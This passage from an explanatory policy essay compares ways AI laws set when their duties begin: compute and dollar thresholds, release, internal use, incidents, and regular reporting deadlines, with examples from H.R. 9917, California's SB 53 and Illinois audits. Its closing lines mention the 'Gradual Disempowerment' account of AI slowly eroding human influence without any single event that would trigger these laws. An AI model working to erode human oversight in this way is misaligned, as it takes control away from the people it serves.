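A model becomes more capable over months, but all these laws depend on events with a specific date. A company has to know in advance when a duty begins, and a court must be able to tell whether the company met it. A fine of $20 million a day can't start on the day a model became "dangerous", because nobody could agree on which day that was. Laws often handle gradual change this way. For example, they let people vote from their eighteenth birthday, even though people mature slowly and at different speeds.

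An AI law does not have to start applying at the exact moment of danger, but it has to start early enough to be useful. Training compute can give the earliest warning, because developers plan large training runs in advance. It is a weaker measure for a model that improves through better methods or new tools. A threshold in dollars also depends on the price of computing. If that price halved, a training run that costs $150 million today would cost $75 million and no longer fall under H.R. 9917, although the resulting model would be just as capable. The annual review of definitions could correct this if officials carry it out.

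Release is easy to prove, but it often comes too late as a trigger for a law, and using it gives a company a reason to keep a powerful model to itself. Internal use comes earlier, but outsiders can't see it and companies can argue about when it begins. Incidents are the best evidence of danger, but a law triggered by one applies only after something has gone wrong. Lawmakers can combine these triggers, as California did in SB 53, so that a model not covered by one is still covered by another.

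Regular deadlines are useful where no event stands out. California's quarterly summaries and Illinois's annual audits come due whether or not a company believes anything has changed. But each covers only one developer. The slow loss of human influence that *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, describes could continue for years without a training run, release or incident that any of these laws would treat as its cause.
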